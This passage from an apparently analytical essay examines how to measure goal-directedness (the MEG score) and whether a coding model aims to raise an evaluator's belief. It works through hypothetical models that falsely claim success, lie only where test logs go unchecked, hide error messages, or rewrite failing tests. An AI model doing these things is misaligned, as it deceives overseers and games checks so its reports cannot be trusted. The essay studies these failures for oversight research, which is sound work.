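One experiment extended the goal region from one square to two, three and four, and scored an optimal policy for each version. The known-utility score uses the environment's real reward function. The unknown-utility score comes from a search over functions of the agent's position, averaged over several runs.

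| Goal squares | Known utility (nats) | Unknown utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The policy is optimal in every row, but its known-utility score in the last two rows is about half its score in the first. MacDermott and colleagues explain that as a goal gets easier, more policies do well at it, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The example of the mouse with two exits leading to cheese showed the same effect.

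The unknown-utility score stays between 32 and 35 because the agent consistently heads for the nearest goal squares, even when four are available. A utility function that rewards only those nearest squares predicts the agent's route better than the real reward function does. The search therefore finds a narrower goal than the one the designers set, and that goal gets a higher score.

This bears on another objection from Rajcic and Søgaard, who ask how one could tell a mouse that wants cheese from a mouse that wants this particular cheese, or wants it now. In CliffWorld, MEG scores the narrower goal higher whenever the agent's behaviour satisfies it. That is reasonable for predicting the next move on the same grid. But if someone took the narrower goal to be what the agent wants, their predictions could be badly wrong once the goal squares were moved. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such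 a score measures the fit between a formal model and a system rather than an objective property of the system. MacDermott and colleagues don't claim much more, since they describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

The first row also allows a check on the search. The real reward function depends only on the agent's position, so a perfect search over functions of position should score at least 37.8, but the average was 34.3. A neural network with 256 hidden units should be able to represent rewards on 40 squares, so the search itself probably fell short, by 3.5 nats on average, even in this very small world. The true unknown-utility scores in the other rows may also be higher than those in the table.

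MacDermott and colleagues report that the score falls as the task gets easier, but they don't discuss the rise from 16.8 to 18.9 in the last row. The rise can't be noise from random starting points, because the known-utility calculation doesn't use any. The definition doesn't guarantee a steady fall. For an optimal policy, the score depends on how much randomness is left among equally good routes, and adding a goal square can reduce that randomness. If two routes tie for best and a new goal square makes one of them better, only that one remains optimal, and the score goes up. The rise could also come from the algorithm, which approaches the limiting score of an optimal policy but has to stop before reaching it. The published numbers don't show which explanation is right.

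In the other experiment, the agent made a random move with some probability and the best move otherwise. Scores fell as random moves became more frequent, which is how a measure of goal-directedness should behave.

| Share of random moves | Known utility (nats) | Unknown utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

An agent that makes the best move nine times in ten would strike most people as strongly directed at the reward, yet it scores only 2.4, a small fraction of what optimal policies got in the first experiment. This is probably because a known-utility score depends only on the average reward. The agent slips as often beside the cliff, where a slip reduces the reward by 10, as it does in the open, which lowers its average. A much more random policy can earn the same average if it makes few of its mistakes near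 the cliff. The score of 2.4 means that the most random such policy is only 2.4 nats away from complete randomness. A freely chosen utility function can penalise the cliff differently and so fit the agent's actual route more closely, which raises the score to 26.1.

So the reward this agent pursued nine times in ten scores less than a tenth as high as some other utility function. A low known-utility score can therefore come from a few mistakes that lose a lot of reward, and doesn't necessarily mean that the agent was pursuing something else.

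### After CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues obtained all these results on a personal laptop, in worlds small enough to list every state in a table. They hoped to extend MEG to neural networks by letting the utility function depend on a network's hidden states as well as its behaviour. As of late 2026, no extension of MEG itself seems to have been published. Researchers who study language models cite MEG but use other measures.

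*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), a later paper that shares an author, Tom Everitt, with the MEG paper, compares how well an agent does with how well it could have done if it had fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means the agent did all it could, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse than chance. This measure separates effort from ability, which MEG does only if the model of the environment includes the agent's limits. If the diagram shows that the mouse can tell where the cheese is, a mouse that fails one time in five gets a MEG score of 0.19 whether it has a poor sense of smell or little interest in cheese.

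Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closest to MEG's setting. They had GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight language model, walk through grid worlds towards a goal square. They discuss MEG but scored the model on how often it chose an optimal move, how random its choices were, and how far those choices diverged from an optimal policy. These measures compare the model with an agent that never makes a mistake, whereas with MEG, one first finds the level of competence at which the goal best predicts the agent's behaviour.

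## What happens when the score's target is the evaluator's belief?

To score the coding model, an observer has to choose a target that the model's message can affect, and the first one in the chain is the evaluator's belief. The way such models are trained is another reason to choose it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs, and training rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when these people see only part of what the model did. They assumed that evaluators form a belief about the rest and prefer whatever looks better given that belief. They proved that if the same events always produce the same observations, the best policy under such feedback is the one whose work looks best on average, whatever its real quality. In one of their examples, an agent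 installing graphics software can stop error messages from reaching the log. If the evaluator isn't suspicious enough of a silent log, training favours hiding the errors.

Raising the evaluator's opinion is therefore a plausible goal for a trained model, though training can also produce habits. In this section, "belief score" means MEG with the evaluator's belief as its target. A small invented example shows how the score behaves and where it is misleading.

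### Two goals for one message

Suppose the coding model finishes a task, sees whether the work is good or flawed, and then either claims success or admits failure. The evaluator sees only this message. A claim of success raises her credence that the work is good to 0.9, and an admission of failure lowers it to 0.1. For simplicity, these values stay the same whatever policy the model follows, though a real evaluator might learn to distrust the model.

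One possible goal is "raise credence", where the utility is the evaluator's credence that the work is good. Another is "make the belief accurate", where the utility is the credence she gives to the truth: her credence if the work is good, and one minus her credence if it is flawed. The target variables for the accuracy goal must include the task state, because a credence of 0.9 is accurate if the work is good and badly wrong if it is flawed.

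Under "raise credence", switching from an admission to a claim gains 0.8, whether or not the work is good. The most random policy at a given average credence therefore claims success equally often on good and flawed tasks. The one that best predicts the real model matches its overall rate of claims, c. Under "make the belief accurate", the truthful message is always worth 0.8 more than the false one, so the best-fitting policy is truthful at the model's overall rate of accurate reports, a. The two scores are

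$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\text{raise}}=\log 2-h(c),\qquad \mathrm{MEG}_{\text{accurate}}=\log 2-h(a),$$

where h(x) = −x log x − (1−x) log(1−x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x.

When half the tasks are good, these formulas give the desired results. A model that always claims success has c = 1 and a = 0.5, so it scores 0.69 on raising credence and 0 on accuracy. An honest model has c = 0.5 and a = 1, so it scores 0 on raising credence and 0.69 on accuracy.

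### When most of the work is good

The score gets worse at separating honest models from misleading ones as the models get better at coding. An honest model that succeeds on 90% of tasks claims success 90% of the time. Someone who assumed its only goal was to raise the evaluator's belief that it had succeeded would predict a claim of success with probability 0.9 on every task, and would usually be right. The average log-probability of the model's messages under that prediction is −0.33, compared with −0.69 for a 50/50 guess, so the honest model scores 0.37 on a goal it doesn't have.

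| Policy | Share of good tasks | Raise credence (nats) | Make the belief accurate (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always claims success | 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Honest | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Misreports half of flawed tasks | 50% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Always claims success | 90% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Honest | 90% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Misreports half of flawed tasks | 90% | 0.49 | 0.49 |

The same problem is worse in Sahbane and colleagues' signalling game, where the signaller is strong 90% of the time. Against an opponent who attacks only those who retreat, the deceptive policy of always defending scores 0.69 on the signaller's own utility function, while the honest policy scores 0.52. The honest signaller gives up some utility when it is weak, but it is weak in only one game out of ten, and an agent that pursued the same utility fairly randomly would do no better overall.

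Neither result is an error in MEG. The score compares a goal with chance, and the goal of raising credence does predict the behaviour of an honest and competent coding model better than chance. But people who ask whether a goal explains a behaviour usually want to know whether it explains the behaviour better than the alternatives do, which requires scoring the alternatives too.

For the honest model with 90% good tasks, accuracy beats raising credence by 0.33 nats per report. Over ten typical reports, nine claims and one admission, that gives odds of about 26 to 1 in favour of accuracy. The admission contributes a factor of ten, because a policy fitted to "raise credence" gives it a probability of 0.1. Each truthful claim contributes a factor of 1.1. If every task in the sample succeeded, there would be no admissions, and both goals would predict every message perfectly.

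Suppose the model claims success on all good tasks and misreports a share m of the flawed ones. If g is the share of good tasks, then c = g + (1−g)m and a = g + (1−g)(1−m). These are equal when m is one half, whatever the value of g, so the two explanations tie there. Raising credence is the better explanation when m is higher, and accuracy is the better one when m is lower. With 90% good tasks, both score 0.49 at the tie, which is 71% of the maximum. Someone who had computed only the belief score might take 0.49 as good evidence that the model was trying to raise the evaluator's credence, even though an interest in accuracy would explain the data equally well.

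A tie can also mean that neither goal fits the model's behaviour well. Suppose a model always claims success on good tasks and flips a coin on flawed ones. A better fit is the goal of having good work recognised, with no preference about what the evaluator believes of flawed work. That goal scores 0.62 when 90% of tasks are good. When half are good, it scores 0.35, compared with 0.13 for each of the two original goals.

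Adding more goals soon stops being informative, though. If the observer searches over every utility function of credence and task state together, the honest model and the one that always claims success both score 0.69, because some function fits each of them perfectly. The search then only measures how predictable the model is. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving a system's own actions out of the target, but that doesn't help here, because one can tell from the evaluator's credence exactly which message the model sent. The comparison therefore only works between goals that someone has named beforehand.

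A system can also behave badly while making the evaluator's beliefs more accurate. Lang and colleagues call one such failure overjustification, in which a system does worse work to keep the evaluator from underrating it. In their example, an agent installs a software package with a long log that the evaluator would rather not read, because she might take a silent log to mean that the agent had skipped the installation. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. The counterpart of overjustification is deceptive inflation, in which a system makes the evaluator overrate its work more and gains a higher rating from her. They prove that if a policy scores highest on the evaluator's feedback but isn't the best, and the best policy doesn't also score highest, then the highest-scoring policy must show overjustification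 or deceptive inflation relative to the best one.

### Scoring only the flawed tasks

"Raise credence" and "make the belief accurate" rank the two messages in the same order on good tasks, so only flawed tasks can separate the two goals. The belief score still has to include the good tasks, because on flawed tasks alone every policy gets the same score on both goals. On a flawed task, accuracy is one minus credence, so the accuracy goal is the credence goal reversed, and reversing a goal leaves MEG unchanged. A fully honest model, which admits failure on every flawed task, then scores 0.69 on "raise credence", the same as a model that lies on every flawed task.

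MacDermott and colleagues defend counting the minimising of a utility as goal-directed on the grounds that the score measures how unlikely it is that a policy did so well, or so badly, by accident. They add that one might prefer to give a negative score to a policy that does worse than chance, and they offer a correction:

$$\mathrm{MEG}^{\pm}_U(\pi)=\mathrm{sign}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\mathrm{unif}}}[U]\right)\cdot\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi).$$

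Here π^unif is the uniformly random policy. In the coding case, choosing messages at random produces an average credence of 0.5. Honest reporting on flawed tasks produces an average credence of 0.1, so its signed score is −0.69. Misreporting 80% of flawed tasks produces an average credence of 0.74 and a score of 0.19, the same score as the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time. Misreporting 20% produces a score of −0.19.

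The signed score on flawed tasks also agrees with the comparison between rival goals. It is positive when the model misreports more than half the flawed tasks, which is exactly when "raise credence" beats "make the belief accurate" on the whole sample. It is probably the more useful of the two numbers for studying false reports, because the share of good tasks no longer affects it.

Adding a sign requires an assumption that behaviour can't justify. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function paired with a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. Reversing the reward function and replacing the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives gives a new pair with exactly the same policy. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't show which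 pair is correct. They argue that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't either, because the reversed pair takes about as much information to describe as the original.

A model that admits failure on every flawed task might therefore be aiming to keep the evaluator's credence low, or aiming to keep it high and choosing the wrong words every time. We dismiss the second explanation because we assume that trained systems tend to move towards their goals rather than away from them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences always requires some assumption of this kind. This one seems safe enough for a model that was rewarded in training for winning approval.

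I am more worried about where the score's zero point falls. A model that misreports 20% of flawed tasks gets a negative score, as though it were trying to lower the evaluator's opinion, but that rate of false reports would alarm any developer.

 

Suppose the AI lies on every flawed task where the evaluator can't see the test log, which is 20% of them, and admits failure on the rest. Its signed score is 0.69 on the tasks she can't check and −0.69 on those she can, but −0.19 when all of them are pooled. The pooled score hides the pattern that would most interest an investigator, so flawed tasks need to be sorted by circumstances such as log access before they are scored.

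### Belief as a means and as an end

A model that wants approval has a reason to raise the evaluator's credence even if it has no interest in credence for its own sake. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about intermediate goals like this, which they call pseudo-terminal because they look like ends. Let D be the decisions, T the final target and S the variables in between. If D and T are independent once one knows S, then

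$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D)\le \mathrm{MEG}_S(D).$$

In the coding case, T is the evaluator's approval and S is her belief. The condition holds if, once we know her credence, learning which message the model sent doesn't help us predict whether she approves. The model then looks at least as directed at her belief as at her approval.

The proof converts any utility function of approval into a utility function of credence. For example, if approval has utility 1 and disapproval has utility 0, and the evaluator approves 80% of the time at a credence of 0.9 and 20% of the time at 0.1, then those credences have utilities of 0.8 and 0.2. These utilities don't depend on the model's policy, because the message affects approval only through credence. Every policy therefore has the same expected utility under both functions, and the most random policy at each level of expected utility is the same. So every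 prediction available under the hypothesis that the model is pursuing approval is also available under the hypothesis that it is pursuing influence over belief. The second hypothesis may allow other predictions too, so its best prediction is at least as good as the first's.

With only two messages, the belief and approval scores are equal for every policy. They can differ when belief has more levels than approval. Suppose a third, vaguer message, "edits complete", leaves the evaluator's credence at 0.6, and she approves whenever her credence is above 0.5. A model that always writes "all tests pass" then scores 1.10 on belief but only 0.41 on approval, because the vaguer message would also have won approval. A model that optimizes only for approval, and picks at random between the two messages that secure it, scores 0.41 on both.

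So belief never scores below approval here, even for a model that cares only about approval, and a high belief score can't show that the model seeks belief for its own sake. Rajcic and Søgaard hold that several intentional interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context. That is true of the two-message case, but only while approval follows belief. If the developer starts approving everything automatically, only a model that wants to be believed still has a reason to mislead.

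The distinction may not change the verdict on intent, since Ward and colleagues' definition also counts the means to an intended end as intended, but it is relevant to predicting what the model will do next.

When the condition holds, the theorem also implies that a low belief score limits how high the approval score can be. The same limit applies to the score for any later variable that depends on the message only through belief, such as the training reward. MacDermott and colleagues point out that there is therefore no need to look arbitrarily far into the future for evidence of goal-directedness.

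But the condition fails easily. Suppose the evaluator approves any friendly message, whatever she believes about the work, and the model is always friendly but claims success or admits failure with equal probability. It scores 0.69 when the target is her approval and 0 when the target is her belief. The belief score misses the behaviour because the friendly tone wins approval without affecting what she believes about the work.

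Tests that the evaluator runs herself can also break the condition, depending on how she uses them. If the results only shape her credence, and her credence alone decides approval, the theorem still applies. Suppose instead that she forms her belief from the message, then runs the tests and approves only if the message didn't mislead her. A model that optimizes for approval does best when her credence is high on good tasks and low on flawed ones. If half the tasks are good, it reports honestly and scores 0.69 on approval and 0 on belief. Adding the test results to the target variables restores the condition, but the search is then over credence and task state again, and every deterministic policy gets the maximum score.

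### The other parts of deception

The belief score measures something close to the intent condition in Ward and co-authors' definition of deception, but it concerns the evaluator's belief rather than her decision to approve. The score provides no evidence about the other two conditions, that the evaluator's belief is false and that the model doesn't share it.

One has to check the work to find out whether the evaluator's belief is false, because the belief score doesn't show this. On good tasks, an honest model always claims success, and its belief score is 0.69, with a positive sign. It moves the evaluator's credence towards the truth as reliably as any liar could move it.

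Lang and colleagues measure how much false belief a policy causes by its overestimation error, which is the amount by which the evaluator's estimate exceeds the real value, or zero if it doesn't. Suppose good work counts as 1 and flawed work as 0. When the work is good on half the tasks, a model that always claims success causes an average overestimation of 0.45. An honest model causes 0.05, because the evaluator keeps a credence of 0.1 that the work is good even after the model admits it is flawed. When the work is good on 90% of tasks, the figures fall to 0.09 and 0.01. The belief score of the model that always claims success is 0.69 in both settings, so how much false belief a policy causes can vary separately from how strongly it appears directed at belief.

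Always claiming success is deceptive inflation under Lang and colleagues' definition, relative to honest reporting, because it increases both the overestimation and the evaluator's average opinion. Meeting the definition shows that the policy misleads and benefits from doing so, but not that the benefit explains the behaviour. A measure of goal-directedness is meant to test that explanation. The belief score doesn't show whether it holds in this example, because the evaluator believes every message and a mere habit of claiming success would also score 0.69.

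The speaker's own belief also needs separate evidence. A model might always report what it believes but misread four out of five failing test logs as passes. On flawed tasks, it would claim success 80% of the time and score 0.19, the same as a model that reads every log correctly and lies about 80% of the failing ones. An experimenter could distinguish the two by making the failures impossible to misread and checking whether the false claims stop.

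Thormann (2026) thinks that behavioural definitions of deception have trouble distinguishing it from error. He adds that skilled deception may look exactly like honesty from the outside, and proposes a definition based on generalised versions of belief and desire, which would tell researchers what to look for inside a model. The misread logs partly support him, since the belief score alone cannot distinguish the two models. But a clearer log would distinguish them, and using one is still a behavioural test. That test would fail against a model that admitted failure only when it recognised the test.

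Whether deception requires intent is disputed. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* argues that people deceive when the function of their behaviour is to mislead, whether or not they intend to. Animals and plants deceive, and most of them can't form intentions. On this account, making someone's credence less accurate counts as misleading them, so raising the evaluator's credence from 0.5 to 0.9 on a flawed task would count even if she never became certain. If training reinforced the line "all tests pass" because it misled evaluators, the line's function is arguably to mislead them, and the model could deceive even with a belief score of zero.

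## What must the model of the environment get right?

The two-message example assumed that the evaluator's credence was 0.9 after a claim of success and 0.1 after an admission of failure. MEG does not depend on the scale or starting point of a utility function, so with two messages any two different credences, even 0.52 and 0.51, produce the same belief score. Once there is a third message, the score depends on how convincing the evaluator finds each message compared with the others, and an analyst who misjudges this can get a score that is off by the full range of possible values.

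### What the analyst has to supply

The analyst first picks a decision and a target. Suppose a model always responds to failing tests by rewriting them so that they pass and then claiming success. The evaluator reads only the test log, and a project manager reads only the closing message. If the decision is what to say in the message and the target is the evaluator's belief, the score is zero, because she never sees the message. If the analyst instead changes the decision to whether to rewrite the tests, or changes the target to the manager's belief, the score is 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options.

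MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG can be misleadingly low when a system aims at something nobody thought to measure. A low score therefore doesn't rule out goal-directedness.

A target can also be too close to the decision. Suppose the target is the text itself, and the model always answers a certain prompt with "all tests pass". A utility function that gives 1 to that string and 0 to every other string predicts the answer perfectly, so the model gets the maximum score. Any other deterministic policy would get it too, though with several prompts the utility function has to take in the prompt as well as the reply. If the model picks its replies partly at random, using the logarithm of each reply's probability as the utility reproduces the policy exactly. The score then measures only how little the model's replies to a prompt vary. Lowering the model's sampling temperature, which controls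 how randomly it picks words, would raise the score without changing any goal it might have.

The diagram also has to show what the model could see. Suppose a model always claims success, and 90% of its work is good. If it saw the test log, the goal of raising credence in its success explains its messages better (0.69 nats) than the goal of making that credence accurate (0.37 nats). If it never saw the log, always claiming success is the most accurate thing it can do. Both goals then score 0.69 nats, so the scores no longer give evidence that the model is directed more toward raising credence than toward accuracy.

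The score can depend heavily on how finely the outputs are divided, which is partly a matter of taste. MEG compares the model with one that picks at random from the list of possible outputs. If the list has nine equally convincing ways to claim success and one way to admit failure, a random choice claims success nine times in ten, so a model that always claims success scores only log 10 − log 9, or 0.11 nats. If the list has one way to claim success and nine ways to admit failure, the same model scores log 10, or 2.30 nats.

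A language model chooses tokens, the word fragments it writes in. For a ten-token message from a vocabulary of 50,000, the maximum score is 108 nats. Nearly all random strings of tokens are gibberish, so a high score at the token level might show little more than that the model writes understandable sentences. Grouping messages by meaning avoids this problem but requires someone to group them.

Finally, the analyst needs to know what the evaluator would believe after messages that the model didn't send. If a model always hedges, its transcripts don't show how evaluators react to a claim without a hedge. So in the coding case, the analyst meets the requirement to run other policies in the environment by sending evaluators claims, hedges and admissions that the model didn't choose, and asking how confident they are in the work.

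Even when a model varies its messages, its transcripts are poor data for estimating how much a claim of success persuades evaluators. The model may claim success mostly on easy tasks, where evaluators would have trusted the work anyway, so the transcripts exaggerate the claim's effect. An experimenter can avoid this bias by assigning the messages instead of letting the model choose them.

### A wrong model of the evaluator

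Suppose the coding model can end a task with a bare claim ("all tests pass"), a hedged claim ("the tests I ran pass, but I haven't checked the timezone cases") or an admission that tests fail. Evaluators have learned to distrust the bare claim, and they take the hedged claim as a sign that the model has checked carefully. The analyst, however, guesses that they find the bare claim most convincing.

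| Message | Analyst's assumed credence | True credence |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Hedged claim | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Admission | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The model always hedges. Under the analyst's figures, hedging produces a credence of 0.6, barely better than the 0.53 average for a message chosen at random. The most random policy that does equally well has a β of 0.64 and hedges 34% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess. The score is 0.02 nats, so the analyst concludes that the goal of raising the evaluator's credence explains almost none of the model's behavior. Under the true figures, hedging raises her credence more than any other message, and the score is log 3, or 1.10 nats.

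The same mistake can also make a score too high. A model that always makes the bare claim scores 1.10 under the analyst's figures. Its true score is zero, because the bare claim leaves the evaluator at 0.5, the same as the average result of choosing messages at random.

Some errors are harmless. If the true credences were 0.7, 0.55 and 0.3, the analyst would have overstated the effect of every message by the same factor, and the scores would still be right. The scores depend on where the hedge's credence falls between the other two, and they are very sensitive to it when it is close to the bare claim's. With the bare claim at 0.9 and the admission at 0.1, a model that always hedges scores 0.37 if the hedge produces a credence of 0.89, but 1.10 if it produces 0.91, because hedging is then the best option instead of the second best. No survey of evaluators could reliably distinguish a credence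 of 0.89 from one of 0.91.

However, the jump occurs only when the model is perfectly consistent. If the model hedges 95% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other messages, the two scores are 0.29 and 0.32. So small errors about the evaluator are a danger mainly when a model always sends the same message, though a few deviations also remove most of its score.

Searching over all utility functions of credence amounts to scoring the model against its own text again, because each credence corresponds to one message. The always-hedging model then scores 1.10 under either set of figures, but this consistency doesn't make the search safer, since under the analyst's figures it just finds a utility function that peaks at 0.6.

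### Evaluators who see only part of the work

The same facts about the evaluator determine what training rewards, and the model from Lang and colleagues shows how. Let s be everything that happened during a task, o the part she observes, and G(s) the value she would place on the work if she saw all of it. On seeing o, she forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened and estimates the value as

$$(BG)(o)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid o)\,G(s).$$

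She then prefers o to another observation o′ with a probability that rises with the difference between the two estimates. The standard training algorithm assumes that she saw everything. It therefore treats her estimate as the true value, and the resulting objective for a policy π is her average estimate,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[(BG)(O(s))\right],$$

where O(s) is what she observes when s happens. The objective she would want is J(π), the average of G(s) itself.

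In Lang and colleagues' software-installation example, hiding errors raises the evaluator's estimate of the agent's work only if she isn't too suspicious of a silent log. The threshold can be calculated using invented values of −1 for a failed installation with a visible error, −1.5 for a hidden failure, and 0 for not attempting the installation. A silent log could mean either of the last two. If the evaluator thinks it means a hidden failure with probability p, she values it at −1.5p. Hiding the error therefore improves her estimate when p is below two thirds and worsens it when p is above two thirds, although the actual outcome is worse either way. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on feedback from a simulated evaluator, the agents stopped hiding errors at the level of suspicion that theory predicted. An analyst who misjudged p could get the direction of the effect wrong.

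The same quantities give a short proof of their theorem about deceptive inflation and overjustification. Write Ē⁺(π) for the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the work under a policy π, and Ē⁻(π) for the average amount by which she underestimates it. Her average estimate differs from the truth by the first minus the second:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar{E}^{+}(\pi)-\bar{E}^{-}(\pi).$$

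Under the theorem's conditions, the policy that training favours has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which means that the overestimates went up or the underestimates went down. A rise in overestimates together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimates together with the lower J is overjustification.

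Lang and colleagues show that telling the training algorithm what the evaluator believes can fail to solve the problem, even if B is exactly right. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so how the evaluator would value the two cases separately cannot be inferred from her choices. A reward function that assigns an absurdly high value to success with hidden errors fits her feedback perfectly. In small proof-of-concept experiments, accounting for her beliefs led to the best policy in three cases out of four, and Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three to luck.

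Where the feedback does determine the values, small errors in the assumed beliefs provably cause only small errors in the inferred values. This is somewhat reassuring for training, but it doesn't remove the jump at a credence of 0.9. A tiny change in values can still change which message is best, and a perfectly consistent policy's score depends on which message is best.

Nobody could write down a belief over everything that might have happened in a real coding session. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider it more realistic to assume that people judge work by its features. In their model, the evaluator assigns each feature a strength based on what she sees, and her estimate is the sum of those strengths, weighted by how much she likes each feature. They mention an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed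 to grasp a ball, and evaluators watching the video sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of it. If the designers had known that the evaluators believed the ball had been grasped, they could have treated the approval as credit for grasping the ball rather than for placing the hand in front of it.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when it leaves no ambiguity about what the evaluator values. This holds, for example, if her beliefs about the available observations span all the combinations of features that can occur. Nobody has an explicit list of a person's features, so they also define a weaker condition called covering, which a substitute model meets if it can represent every set of values and feedback that the true model allows. A complete substitute that covers the true model can replace it for inferring values. They suggest building one from the internal representations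 of large AI models, but this proposal is preliminary and they report no experiments.

Covering probably isn't enough for the belief score, which needs the evaluator's credence that the code works. Covering guarantees that some linear translation turns the substitute's features into the evaluator's own, but it doesn't identify which combination of them is that credence. Asking her for it is more direct, at least if she can put a number on it.

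### Whose model counts?

The system being scored may also be wrong about the evaluator. Suppose the coding model itself expects the figures 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, perhaps because it trained with more trusting evaluators. If its goal is to be believed, it will always make the bare claim. Its score is zero under the evaluator's true credences and 1.10 under its own expectations, which in everyday terms means it is trying to convince her and failing.

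MEG is defined on the real environment, so it returns the zero. That figure is right for measuring whether the model's messages are raising credence, but not for measuring intent. Ward and colleagues faced the same choice, so their subjective definition of intention treats the causal diagram as the agent's own model of the world. An analyst who takes this approach has to find out what the agent's model of the world is.

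In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can learn about a system by watching it. The observer sees the system's decisions, their consequences and the utility. They assume that the system acts as if it had a causal model of the world and always takes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume that the system is grounded, meaning that its expectations about the effects of each decision are correct in the setting where the observer has watched it.

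Even then, two causal models can fit everything observed. In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies, and doctors then want to use it for patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Under one causal model, the first treatment works for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. Both models match the original data exactly, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

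Observation can still rule some decisions out. If someone forces a condition z that used to occur only some of the time, then for decisions a and b with good or bad outcomes,

$$\text{advantage of } a \text{ over } b \;\ge\; P_a(z,\text{good})+P_b(z,\text{bad})-1,$$

where P_a(z, good) is how often, after decision a, the condition occurred by itself and the outcome was good. If the right side is positive, the system must prefer a to b in the new setting.

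This applies to an evaluator who sometimes opens the test log. Suppose the developer announces that evaluators will now open every log, and an observer wants to predict whether the model will stop making false claims on flawed tasks. In the past, evaluators who opened the log rejected all false claims and approved half of the honest admissions. If they opened it 40% of the time, the bound on the advantage of honesty is 0.2 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.4, so the observer can't rule out further false claims. If they opened it 80% of the time, the bound is 0.4 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.2, so honesty must have the advantage. The bound is above zero only if they opened the log more than two thirds of the time.

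Even hundreds of rejected claims wouldn't settle the matter, because the evaluators chose when to open the log. The model might think that only suspicious evaluators opened it, and that the others would approve its claims even if they opened it too.

Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. Relaxing the other assumptions also weakens the bounds. They consider a medical AI that pursues its own notion of health instead of the recorded one. If the two agree at least 90% of the time when the record shows a healthy patient, the guaranteed minimum for one treatment's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If their relationship is unknown, it falls to −1, the lowest possible value. A developer who records approvals while the model pursues something else faces much the same problem.

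Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach a more hopeful result, because in their setting an experimenter can give the agent goals. They consider agents that accept instructions made up of a series of subgoals and carry them out nearly as well as possible. The experimenter offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and its first action reveals which one it is better placed to achieve. Enough of these choices determine how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. If P is the true probability, n the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle, and δ its maximum failure rate relative to an optimal agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

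$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a probability of one half and 51 subgoals, the error bound is 0.10 for a perfect agent and 0.14 for one with a 50% failure rate. In a test environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with low average error, even though the agents broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals.

The method recovers the probabilities of the real environment. Richens and colleagues note that if one instead assumes the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model of the environment, the same method recovers that subjective model. In principle, an analyst of intent would want the subjective model, because it would include how the coding model expects evaluators to respond to each message.

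The theorem doesn't cover this case yet. It assumes that the agent observes the whole state of the environment, but the coding model can't observe an evaluator's belief. It also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for immediate outcomes, its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities. Writing a closing message that wins or loses approval at once is close to a task with only an immediate outcome. Instructing a model to persuade a reviewer can show what it expects to work under that instruction, but the same expectations may not guide it when it hasn't been told to persuade.

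### Fitting the goal and the evaluator together

If an analyst inferred the evaluator's credences from the same transcripts as the goal, the belief score would be worthless in the three-message example. If the model always hedges, setting the hedge's credence at 0.95 makes the model look perfectly directed at raising her belief, and setting it at 0.05 makes it look perfectly directed at lowering it. As with the reversed reward functions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, the analyst needs some information from outside the transcripts.

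Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually assume a model of how rewards lead to behaviour, such as the exponential formula that MEG also uses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, asked what happens when that assumption is slightly wrong. They call an assumption robust to a given error if the inferred reward function is guaranteed to stay within some distance of the true one. Their distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. (An earlier paper of theirs, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), classed reward functions only as equivalent or not, so it couldn't distinguish small errors in the inferred reward from large ones.) They conclude that very mild errors in the assumption can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

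This applies most directly to MEG when the goal is unknown, because the search then returns a utility function that someone may take for the system's real goal. When the analyst names the goal in advance, there is no reward function to infer, and fitting β allows for any degree of competence. The analyst could still get the options or the environment wrong.

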